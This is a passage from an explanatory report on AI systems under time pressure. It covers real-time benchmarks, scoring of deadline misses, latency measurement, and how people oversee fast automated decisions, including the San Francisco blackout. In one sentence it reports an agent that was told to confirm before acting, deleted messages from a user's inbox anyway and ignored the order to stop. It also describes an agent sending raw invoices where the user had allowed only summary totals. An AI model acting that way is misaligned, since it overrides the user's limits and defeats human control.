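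Stopping the clock while the models generated their messages produced only two successes in 50 attempts. On simpler bombs with one puzzle, the average success rate rose from 9.5 to 24.4 per cent. In real time, GPT-5.2 usually failed by running out of time, and 10 per cent of its failures came from making too many mistakes. With the clock stopped, that share rose to 67 per cent. In some of the runs that timed out, the model would have given wrong answers if it had had more time.

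These models are older than those in Realtime-Bench, and Parekh and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning because it took about a minute per turn. The models might have solved more puzzles with extended reasoning on and unlimited time.

People don't always outperform AI models under time pressure. In Realtime-Bench, human players completed 72 per cent of the games, while the best AI model completed 31.7 per cent. On the website tasks, humans completed 7.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2 per cent. Humans acted about every 0.9 seconds, but reacting quickly doesn't help much when they are still working out unfamiliar booking rules.

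### How far do these results apply to safety?

These results are a good reason not to choose a model for urgent work based on its score in a test that pauses the clock. Claude Opus 5 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash with the clock paused but well behind it in real time. Huang and colleagues' vehicle trial, described earlier, showed the same problem.

The failure rates themselves don't transfer to cars or hospitals. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres between two Realtime-Bench screenshots. *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for testing AI agents, measured timing errors of up to 2 seconds in Gaia2's delivery of scheduled events. A 2-second error hardly matters when the assistant has three minutes to order a cab, but it is more than four times the total time available in the braking example.

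Most of these tests also put one general-purpose model in charge of everything, often through a public internet service. A robot maker would normally add a fast controller and a safe fallback. A model that fails in a game might therefore still be useful as the slow planner in a well-designed machine, but these tests can't show whether that machine would be safe.

The scoring in these tests doesn't reflect how harmful a failure would be. In Freeway, a player hit by a car goes back to the start, so a collision only causes a delay. In Realtime-Bench, losing an auction counts the same as crashing. Streaming accuracy comes closer to a safety test because it uses real driving video, but a misplaced box around a distant pedestrian can lower the score as much as one around a pedestrian directly ahead.

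Consistency matters more for safety than average performance. GPT-6 Astra completed half of Realtime-Bench's tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 36 per cent all three times. Someone deciding whether to let a machine work near people would need to know the share of tasks it completes every time, measured over far more than three attempts.

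## How should an evaluation measure and report deadline misses?

An evaluation should score the action the system actually took, which is the fallback whenever the answer is late. It should time each case from the event that set the deadline. Simpler measures, such as average latency or accuracy multiplied by the on-time rate, can make a system look good even when the answers that matter most are late. Showing that fewer than one decision in a million is late takes about three million trials, and many more if misses come in bursts.

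### What averages and percentiles leave out

A system's average latency can be well below its deadline even when some of its answers arrive late. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025) describes a set of speed tests for the computers that run AI in cars. On a shared server, one of the benchmark's image-recognition networks took about 75 milliseconds per image on average, but the slowest 1 in 1,000 took at least 102. If the deadline were 100 milliseconds, an engineer who saw only the average would see a 25-millisecond margin and not know that at least 1 in 1,000 images missed the deadline.

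An engineer cannot tell from the mean or median delay how many answers were late. Krishnamachari (2026) points out in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that a few very long delays dominate the mean, while the median ignores them.

Percentiles such as the 99.9th, the time that only 1 in 1,000 responses exceeds, are more useful, but people often combine them wrongly. Tene (2015), in *How NOT to Measure Latency*, gives an example with the longest delay in each of 15 minutes. Fourteen are between 0 and 8 and the other is 601, so the average is 42, which isn't close to any of them. To find the tail latency for a whole day, an engineer has to keep the individual times, or a detailed histogram of them, instead of averaging hourly percentiles.

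If the deadline is known, the deadline miss rate is the most direct measure. But it treats every miss as equally bad.

### Why accuracy times the on-time rate misleads

Suppose a car's software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 99 per cent are correct and 95 per cent are on time. Multiplying the two rates gives 94 per cent, which is close to the true share of decisions that were both correct and on time, since that share must lie between 94 and 95 per cent. But the 50 late decisions may all have come at crowded crossings, where the software had the most to process and a wrong action could do the most harm. This measure counts them the same as 50 late decisions on an empty road.

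Delivered value avoids this problem. It is the worth of the action the system executed, which is the fallback action when the answer was late. *Late but Valuable* shows how far the shortcut of multiplying two averages can differ from delivered value.

Measure each answer's value as its gain over the fallback, and suppose that all answers are valid. Let t be the share that arrive on time. The average value of all the answers is then

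t × (value of on-time answers) + (1 − t) × (value of late answers)

The shortcut multiplies this average by t. But late answers contribute nothing, because the system carries out the fallback instead, so the delivered value is only t × (value of on-time answers). Subtracting the delivered value from the prediction gives

overprediction = t(1 − t) × (value of late answers − value of on-time answers)

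Suppose half the answers are on time, and on-time answers are worth 0.05 on average and late ones 0.35. The average answer is worth 0.2, so the shortcut predicts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The system actually delivers half of 0.05, or 0.025. The formula gives the same difference, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

The error is zero if every answer is on time, if every answer is late, or if late and on-time answers are worth the same. For a given difference in value between late and on-time answers, the error is largest when half the answers are late. If late answers are worth less, the shortcut's prediction is too low. When some answers are invalid, t is the on-time share of the valid ones, and the error is multiplied by the share of answers that are valid.

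### An experiment with recorded answers

*Late but Valuable* tested the shortcut on 1,200 decisions about simulated laboratory samples. Claude Haiku 5.5 answered each one twice, once directly and once after reasoning, under a prompt that allowed 60 seconds. The researchers recorded when each answer arrived, then worked out what would have happened with a 2.1-second deadline by replacing every late answer with the fallback, which was to reject the sample.

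Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting earned almost zero. The simulation specified every probability, so the researchers could calculate the expected value of each action.

| | Direct answers | Answers after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 96% | 45% |
| Average value when on time | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Average value when late | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| Value predicted by the shortcut | 0.048 | 0.073 |
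| Value delivered | 0.049 | 0.023 |

Someone using the shortcut would choose reasoning and get less than half the value that direct answers delivered.

The late answers were worth more because they more often accepted the sample, and only accepting can improve on a fallback of rejection. After reasoning, the model took a median of 4.6 seconds to accept a sample and 2.0 seconds to reject one, so only 45 of its 231 acceptances were in time. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning were worth 0.53 on average, and none of them met the deadline. Harder decisions may both need more reasoning and offer more to gain, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning itself created the value.

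Part of the error came from mixing different kinds of decisions. When the researchers applied the shortcut separately to groups of similar decisions, its prediction for reasoning fell to 0.047, still twice the actual result. In this comparison, the shortcut overstated the advantage of reasoning over direct answers by 0.024 points per decision (95 per cent confidence interval 0.017 to 0.032).

A repeat with 300 new decisions found a similar overstatement, 0.019 (interval 0.004 to 0.034). Direct answers delivered more in the first run, but reasoning delivered more in the second, by a margin that could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the shortcut than about which mode a laboratory should use.

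### The fallback changes the result

The researchers also scored the same answers as if the laboratory made the unsafe choice, accepting the sample, whenever an answer was late. An answer could then add value only by rejecting a sample that was probably bad. With deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds, the shortcut now understated the advantage of reasoning in both the original run and the repeat. At 2.1 seconds, the direction of the error differed between the two runs.

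Lateness also lowered results much more when the fallback was unsafe. In the original run, reasoning delivered 0.025 points less than direct answers at 2.1 seconds when the fallback was rejection, and 0.222 points less when it was acceptance. A result measured with one fallback therefore can't be applied to a machine that uses another.

A second model call can serve as a better fallback. In another test, the researchers considered a system that asks for a direct answer and a reasoned one at the same time. It uses the reasoned answer if that arrives in time, otherwise the direct answer, and rejects the sample only if both are late. Using recorded answers to 600 decisions with a 2.1-second deadline, this system would have used the reasoned answer 327 times, used the direct answer 272 times and rejected one sample. Counting every late reasoned answer as a system failure would have put the failure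 rate at almost half.

The combination delivered 0.052 points per decision at that deadline, compared with 0.035 for the better single mode. Averaged over five deadlines from 2.1 to 60 seconds, the gain was only 0.008 points, and the two calls cost 1.8 times as much as reasoning alone. In a live run on 600 new decisions at 2.1 and 4 seconds, the average gain was 0.0125 points, but the confidence interval just included zero.

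### Choosing a model for a particular deadline

Scoring models by delivered value can also change which one looks best. *Late but Valuable* compared several Claude models on 480 decisions, divided equally among easy, conflicting and hard cases. The table gives the value five configurations delivered under different deadlines. A perfect decision-maker would have scored 0.476.

| Model | 2.1 s | 4 s | 10 s | 60 s |
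|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, with reasoning | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Sonnet 5.5, answering directly | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| Fable 5.1, with reasoning | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 |
| Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 |
| Opus 5.5, with reasoning and faster paid service | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 |

Standard Opus is far better than Sonnet when they have a minute to answer, but it delivers about a sixth as much as Sonnet when the limit is 2.1 seconds. Paying for faster service helps Opus a great deal with a 4-second limit but hardly at all with a 60-second limit.

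The shortcut may still lead to a sensible choice. Using it to pick a configuration, instead of choosing by delivered value, changed the net value in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and those differences could have been due to chance. But a safety engineer usually needs to know how well the chosen system will work, as well as which system is best.

These tasks are much simpler than real laboratory work. Each has one final decision, and an exact calculation solves it better than any language model can, so the results do not show how much value a real laboratory would lose. All the models compared came from one company. The prompts stated a 60-second limit, and a model told about a shorter deadline might answer differently. In a follow-up with two of the models, stating the real deadline changed the delivered value by at most 0.02, though the true change could be as large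 as 0.048.

Outside a simulation, evaluators have to decide what each outcome is worth, as PhysioNet did when it assigned points to early and late sepsis warnings. If they can't agree on values, they can at least count a late action as a failure, as Gaia2 does, and report the results separately for easy and hard cases.

### When the clock starts and stops

Timing should start at the event that sets the deadline, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a measurement becoming available. In the laboratory simulations, timing only from when the request was sent would have left out most of the delay.

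Engineers don't have to choose a single starting event in advance if they record the time at every step, from the sensor reading to the movement of the brakes. They can then calculate the latency from any of these events and see how long each step took. The devices' clocks have to agree closely, or the differences between them will look like delays.

The testing software can add delays of its own. In *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026) tried several common tools on a simulated server that responded almost instantly. At a target of 1,000 requests a second, single-process tools reported delays of 8 milliseconds to 58 seconds. The tools were overloaded and recorded each token when they processed it, which could be long after it arrived. An engineer could easily attribute such a delay to the model.

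### Testing under realistic load

A busy server can make most of a model's answers late, as it did with Qwen3-8B, so the test has to reproduce the way requests will arrive. *LLMRunner* (2026) describes two ways to generate requests. In an open-loop test, requests arrive at a chosen rate whether or not the system has answered the earlier ones. In a closed-loop test, a fixed number of simulated users each wait for an answer, pause to read it, and then send another request.

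A closed-loop test suits a chatbot, whose users wait for each reply, but it poorly represents a road or a hospital ward, where new hazards arise whether or not the computer has dealt with the last one. Brooker (2023) explains that if a system will face an open loop in use, a closed-loop test can greatly underestimate its tail latency, because the test's waiting users prevent a long queue from forming.

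Testers may also apply less load than they think. When Chandrasekar and Kramberger set two widely used tools to send 1,000 requests a second, one sent 146 and the other 443. Such tools may not report the shortfall. Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend recording how far behind schedule each request was sent, and accepting a test only if the 99th percentile of these delays is under a millisecond.

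An evaluation should also run the model with the settings used in deployment. In one set of tests, a server produced 21 per cent more tokens a second when the randomness in the model's choice of words was turned off. Repeating the same prompts can also make a server look faster than it is, because it may reuse earlier work.

### Requests that were never sent

A test can understate the delays caused by a stall if it waits for each answer before sending the next request. In Tene's example, a system answers 100 requests a second, each in 1 millisecond, for 100 seconds, then freezes for another 100 seconds. Such a test records 10,000 answers at 1 millisecond and one at 100 seconds, for an average of about 11 milliseconds.

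But another 10,000 requests were due during the freeze. The first would have waited 100 seconds and the last about 10 milliseconds, so the true average response time over the whole period is about 25 seconds. If the deadline was 100 milliseconds, the test program would have recorded one miss in 10,001 requests, while the real miss rate was about 50 per cent.

Tene calls this error coordinated omission, because the test program and the stalled system together leave out the worst cases. The error can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose a second system slows down instead of freezing, and takes 5 milliseconds per answer during the same 100 seconds. It never misses the deadline, but its recorded 99.99th percentile is 5 milliseconds, compared with 1 millisecond for the system that froze.

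An evaluation should time each request from when it was due to be sent. For a car's camera, that means counting every frame the software should have processed, including those it skipped. MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf tests, once had a similar rule. Its *MLPerf Inference* describes an older test that sent a new request at every deadline. If the system was still busy, the test dropped the request and counted it as late. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* shows that later versions wait for the previous answer before sending the next request. They therefore no longer count requests that a stall held up.

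Crashes also need careful reporting. Krishnamachari advises researchers to decide before a test which runs they will exclude, and to report how many they excluded. If software crashes in 5 per cent of runs and the tester drops those runs without saying so, the report will omit what may be its most important result.

### How many trials does a rare miss need?

Suppose a system makes n decisions in a test and misses no deadlines. If its true miss rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. For small p, that gives

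p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the risk of death is below about 3 per cent.

The same rule shows how long a test must run without a miss. The times below are for a system that makes ten decisions a second.

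| Miss rate to rule out | Trials without a miss | Length of test | Average time between misses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3.5 days | 28 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 347 days | 116 days |

At ten deadlines per second, a miss rate of one in a million means about one miss every 28 hours of operation. A thousand cars each driving an hour a day would together miss about 36 deadlines a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fallback.

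Standard speed tests are not designed to support such claims. The automotive page of MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes a test that sends 100,000 requests at a constant rate and reports the latency that 99.9 per cent of them stay within. If that latency just equals the deadline, a system making ten decisions a second will miss the deadline about once every 100 seconds. Shojaei and colleagues chose this percentile as a compromise, because companies can complete the test in about a day, while rarer delays would take weeks to measure.

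A system also has to be much better than its target to pass reliably. If its true miss rate is one in 10 million, it has a 74 per cent chance of completing three million trials without a miss. A system with a true miss rate of one in a million has a 5 per cent chance. But if its developers restart the test after every miss and report only the clean run, they have about an even chance of getting one within 14 attempts. To make the same claim honestly after one miss, they need about 4.7 million trials in total, including the miss.

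### When misses come together

The 3/n rule assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely. This assumption often fails on computers, because an overheated chip or a full queue delays many decisions in a row.

Suppose a fault occasionally freezes a system for ten seconds, so that it misses 100 deadlines each time. A test of three million decisions with no misses then shows only that freezes start less than about once in a million decisions. At 100 misses per freeze, the miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take a test of 300 million decisions, or nearly a year on one machine. In general, the number of decisions needed grows in proportion to the average number of misses in a burst.

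Even a very long test may cover only one set of conditions. A million decisions by one computer in a cool laboratory can't replace tests on hot days or on other computers. Krishnamachari therefore recommends treating each independent run as one data point, however many measurements it contains. *Late but Valuable* did this when it tested a busy server, basing its statistics on 12 separate sessions instead of the 72 answers it scored in each condition. If 60 independent runs all finish without a freeze, that shows only that fewer than about 5 per cent of such runs would have one.

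For a single long run, Krishnamachari suggests estimating uncertainty by resampling whole stretches of time instead of individual decisions. Each stretch should be long enough to contain a complete burst of misses, so that neighbouring misses stay together. Resampling can't reveal a kind of failure that never happened during the run, so engineers should also deliberately create likely causes of failure, for example by heating the chip or filling the queue.

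Bursts of missed deadlines matter for safety as well as for statistics. Some controllers require a limit on misses within any k consecutive steps, and an evaluator can check that limit only if it records which steps missed their deadlines. The length of the longest burst, in seconds, is especially useful because engineers can compare it with how long the machine can safely operate without a new command.

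For many AI systems, nobody will be able to run enough trials to show that dangerous misses are rare enough. Their developers then have to rely on the fallback and test that it also takes effect in time.

### What a report should state

- The deadline, where it comes from, and the events that start and stop the clock.
- The fallback action, and the value the system delivered with it, compared with using the fallback every time.
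- The number of misses and the number of cases, including skipped requests, invalid answers and crashed runs.
- The tail latency and the single longest delay.
- Separate results for easy and hard cases, with the value of late and on-time answers.
- The longest run of consecutive misses.
- The hardware, the model's version and settings, other software that was running, and the intended and actual rates of requests.
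- The number of independent runs, and the highest miss rate that the results cannot rule out.

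## Can a person review a decision that must be made in seconds?

A person can review a decision within seconds only if it is simple, they are already paying attention, and they have no other requests to answer first. Drivers need two or three seconds on average to take over from automation, and people approving a software agent's actions typically spend 8 to 40 seconds on each. When many requests arrive together, the wait for a reviewer can be far longer than the review. People can still control fast systems by setting rules beforehand, provided the rules settle the decision instead of sending it back to a person.

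### How long does a person take?

Before acting, a person has to notice that something needs attention, understand it and decide what to do. The action, such as moving a foot to the brake, also takes time. In driving research, takeover time covers all these steps, from when the car signals the driver to take over or the hazard begins until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 520 experimental conditions. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres. The averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individual drivers must have varied even more. Even the shortest of these averages is longer than the 0.45 seconds available in the braking example.

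| Condition | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| High urgency, such as a collision within 8 seconds | 2.25 s |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s |
| Driver not holding a device | 2.54 s |
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | 3.61 s |

Part of this range reflects choice, since the slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry. But conditions with longer averages also had a wider spread. The standard deviation was 9.3 seconds in the countdown experiment, compared with 0.24 seconds in one where drivers braked for a red stop sign. A designer who allows only the average time will leave many drivers with too little time.

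*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent, with a long tail of slow responses. Only five of the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) notes that times measured on the road can differ substantially from those measured in simulators.

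Zhang and colleagues summarise one earlier review that concluded a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds' warning, and another that concluded 10 seconds seems adequate. At 100 km/h, a car covers 278 metres in 10 seconds, so its software would have to detect the need for help that far ahead. In the Tempe crash, the operator looked up about one second before impact.

A driver can take over quickly but still do it badly, by grabbing the wheel before understanding the traffic and steering into the next lane without checking it.

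### Approving, supervising and reviewing afterwards

With prior approval, a person has to agree before the system acts. With supervision, the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. With later review, a person examines the action afterwards.

| Form of oversight | When the person must respond | Harm the person can prevent | Effect of a slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before the action | All the harm from a bad action | The action waits, which may itself cause harm |
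| Supervision | Before the harm becomes irreversible | Whatever has not happened yet | The harm continues |
| Later review | Before the system repeats the mistake | Repeats, and damage that someone can undo | The mistake may happen again |

Suppose a software agent wrongly starts deleting 1,000 files at ten a second. If a supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice and stop it, she loses 200 files. If she reviews the work an hour later, she loses all 1,000, though she could restore them if she had a backup. Requiring her approval before each deletion could save every file, but at 8 seconds per request, approving 1,000 legitimate deletions would take over two hours.

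Supervision also depends on a stop command that works. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Many software developers combine these forms. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 per cent said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, and 52 per cent said they check the result once the agent has finished. Checking afterwards suits code, which a developer can usually restore. For brakes, where a late decision can kill a pedestrian, later review is mainly useful for improving the next version of the software.

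### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes also asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that this worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stayed at dark intersections. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of when emergency services were affected.

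| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 | Confirmation requests surge |
| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, and a stopped Waymo car blocks it on the way |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo's hotline and ask it to move the car |
| 5:43 | Dispatchers call about another Waymo car, which is blocking a street near a fire |
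| 5:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the car near the fire |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service, and city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | Reports to the city about self-driving cars peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city did not say whether this harmed the patient. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, including a 53-minute call spent mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

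SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says in its summary of a later city hearing that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It appears to have counted stops as cars. Waymo reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to the summary, people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

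Waymo said in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It attributed the delays to a spike in confirmation requests, under a procedure it had adopted out of caution when its fleet was smaller. At the hearing, a Waymo manager accepted full responsibility for the poor communication with the city, The Voice of San Francisco reported. City officials objected that firefighters and police had become a roadside assistance service for Waymo.

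Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began having trouble. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes another expert, who said the blackout was not unusual because California often loses power.

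Koopman is right that Waymo could have prevented much of the disruption without changing its software. But the cars' design also contributed, because they waited for an answer however long it took. Stopping is reasonably safe for one car at a quiet junction, but dozens of stopped cars can block roads that ambulances need. The backlog does not explain every obstruction. A Waymo car was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge, and it is unclear from the city's account whether the car that blocked the ambulance was waiting for confirmation.

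### How a queue turns 30 seconds into six minutes

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request help, so the following calculation assumes both the request rate and the handling time. It shows how such a queue behaves, not what happened that evening.

Suppose 1,500 cars share 70 agents. Each request takes an agent 30 seconds, and each car asks again 300 seconds after its last answer. Together the agents clear 70/30 = 2.33 requests a second, so they need 643 seconds to answer every car once. Each car spends 300 of those seconds driving and the other 343 waiting for its answer. At any moment about 800 cars are standing still. With N cars, c agents, a handling time h and a gap g between an answer and the next request, the wait is

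wait = N × h/c − g

The formula applies once there are more requests than the agents can handle. Otherwise, if requests arrive evenly, the wait is just the handling time. With the figures above, the limit is 770 cars.

| Cars | Agents | Gap between requests | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 70 | 300 s | 30 s |
| 829 | 70 | 300 s | 55 s |
| 1,500 | 70 | 300 s | 343 s |
| 829 | 35 | 300 s | 411 s |
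| 1,500 | 140 | 300 s | 30 s |
| 1,500 | 70 | 600 s | 43 s |

Doubling the number of cars from 750 to 1,500 makes the wait more than eleven times as long. A company could therefore see no problem for hours and then have hundreds of stopped cars after a modest rise in requests. The fourth row may be more realistic than the second, because agents also had to serve Waymo's other cities.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff alone would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If a human agent clears a blocked car before the one in front of it, the blocked car still can't move.

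### Advice based on an old picture

Crossing a network also delays remote advice. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this delay in February 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, lists average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Zoox gave a worst case of 333 milliseconds and May Mobility gave one of 500, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Waymo's typical delay was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

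The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Most of these agents only advise the car, and nobody has established a safe limit for delays in advice. Tesla's agents can also drive the car at up to 10 mph, which makes its missing figures more important.

For advice, the person's response time probably matters more than the network delay. A network delay of 250 milliseconds each way adds half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 7 metres. A pedestrian can walk about 40 metres in the 30 seconds an agent might take to decide that a crossing is clear. Unless the agent looks again before answering, the advice may be out of date even with no network delay.

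The companies replied that their cars can reject bad advice. Zoox said its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". This safeguard helps against obvious dangers, such as someone stepping in front of the car. It is weaker on the question sent to the remote agent, because the car's software had low confidence in its own answer to that question. In one case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The senator's office asks whether a slow connection contributed, but the known error was in the advice itself.

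### What hurried approval looks like

People who approve software agents' actions face a milder version of the same problem. Usually no one gets hurt if they take a minute, but frequent requests interrupt their work. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In their survey, a third of those asked said they skim requests, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

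In Yan's experiment, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They took 142 seconds for all 18, about 8 seconds per action, and approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had requested. Not all of those actions were harmful. For example, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they still approved 32 per cent, and some of those approvals let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete a file.

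Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports a larger test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request. Only 13.6 per cent of them refused the command. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic sells that check as part of its product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because their own projects were not at risk. But the decline over a session resembles the alert fatigue seen in hospitals.

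Some dangerous requests also look harmless. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient is correct, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoices. A reviewer has to trace the file's history to see the problem.

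They gave 80 people such requests with different amounts of evidence:

| What the reviewer saw | Median time | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

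The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Overall, reviewers made better decisions when they had more evidence, which took twice as long to read. With a 10-second deadline, the typical reviewer would not finish even with the short description. Even with the best display and no deadline, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Helping people review faster may not make them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors sooner and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

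These experiments did not vary the deadline, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected pathologists using an AI assistant. A measure of their reliance on its advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when they had to hurry. The increase is modest but undesirable, because a reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people likewise said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing a task over understanding how the AI had done it.

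Expertise offers limited protection against hasty approval. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved some kinds of action without a close look.

### Deciding beforehand

If people can't decide well in seconds, they can make the decision earlier, when they have time to think. A trading firm does this when it sets a limit and has its software block any order above it at machine speed.

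Yan tested whether ordinary users would write such rules. Another 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked fewer of these actions than people who had set no rules and decided on each action individually. The "never" rules blocked 31 such actions without taking up anyone's time, but people seldom chose them.

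Waymo's confirmation procedure had a similar weakness. The company had already decided how its cars should treat a dark traffic signal, but the procedure sent some of those decisions back to a person. Waymo says it can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there make fewer requests. One person's decision can then replace hundreds of separate confirmations. In the queue above, halving the rate of requests cuts the wait from 343 seconds to 43. However, a mistaken rule could affect every car in the area at once.

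An automated check can handle cases too varied for a simple rule. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from and blocks forbidden actions. In tests with one agent, it cut the share of unsafe actions that took effect from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. These checks still miss some dangers, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Such review is more realistic when people have only a few requests to consider.

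### Answering the most urgent requests first

In the example with 1,500 cars, one of the 70 agents becomes free about every 0.4 seconds. If a car blocking an ambulance goes to the front of the queue, it gets an answer in about 30 seconds instead of 343. If only a few cars are urgent, the other cars wait only slightly longer.

But sorting requests does not add capacity. If half of the 1,500 cars counted as urgent, they would take up nearly all the agents' time, and the rest would wait more than three hours.

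Someone also has to know which requests are urgent. A stationary robotaxi may not detect an ambulance two streets away. San Francisco's dispatchers knew where the ambulances were but were waiting on hold. An emergency line therefore needs its own staff, who stay available during a surge in routine requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the hearing that it had created a system for prioritising problems and trained more hotline staff, but it would not disclose the ratio of remote agents to cars.

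Even perfect sorting of requests doesn't reduce the time a person needs to understand each one. Sorting can shorten a six-minute wait, but it can't help with a braking decision, which must be made faster than a person can review it.

### Waiting somewhere safe

Prior approval works best when the system can wait without causing harm. A software agent can usually leave an e-mail unsent for an hour. A robotaxi can wait at the kerb, but not in the middle of a junction. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars will typically pull over if they can't reach a remote agent in time. This assumes the car can find a space and get there without help.

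Smith has argued for a minimum standard for a safe stopping condition. He thinks a car that pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not qualify for the level of automation that Waymo claims. Where cars stop matters even more for a fleet, because twenty robotaxis may not fit on a street that has room for one to park.

Suspending service early reduces the number of cars that need help. In the example, 70 agents can serve at most 770 cars without a growing wait, so withdrawing half of the 1,500 would remove the queue. Waymo told the hearing that it did not cancel trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It could have stopped accepting new trips sooner and still let those passengers finish theirs. It now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help it act earlier.

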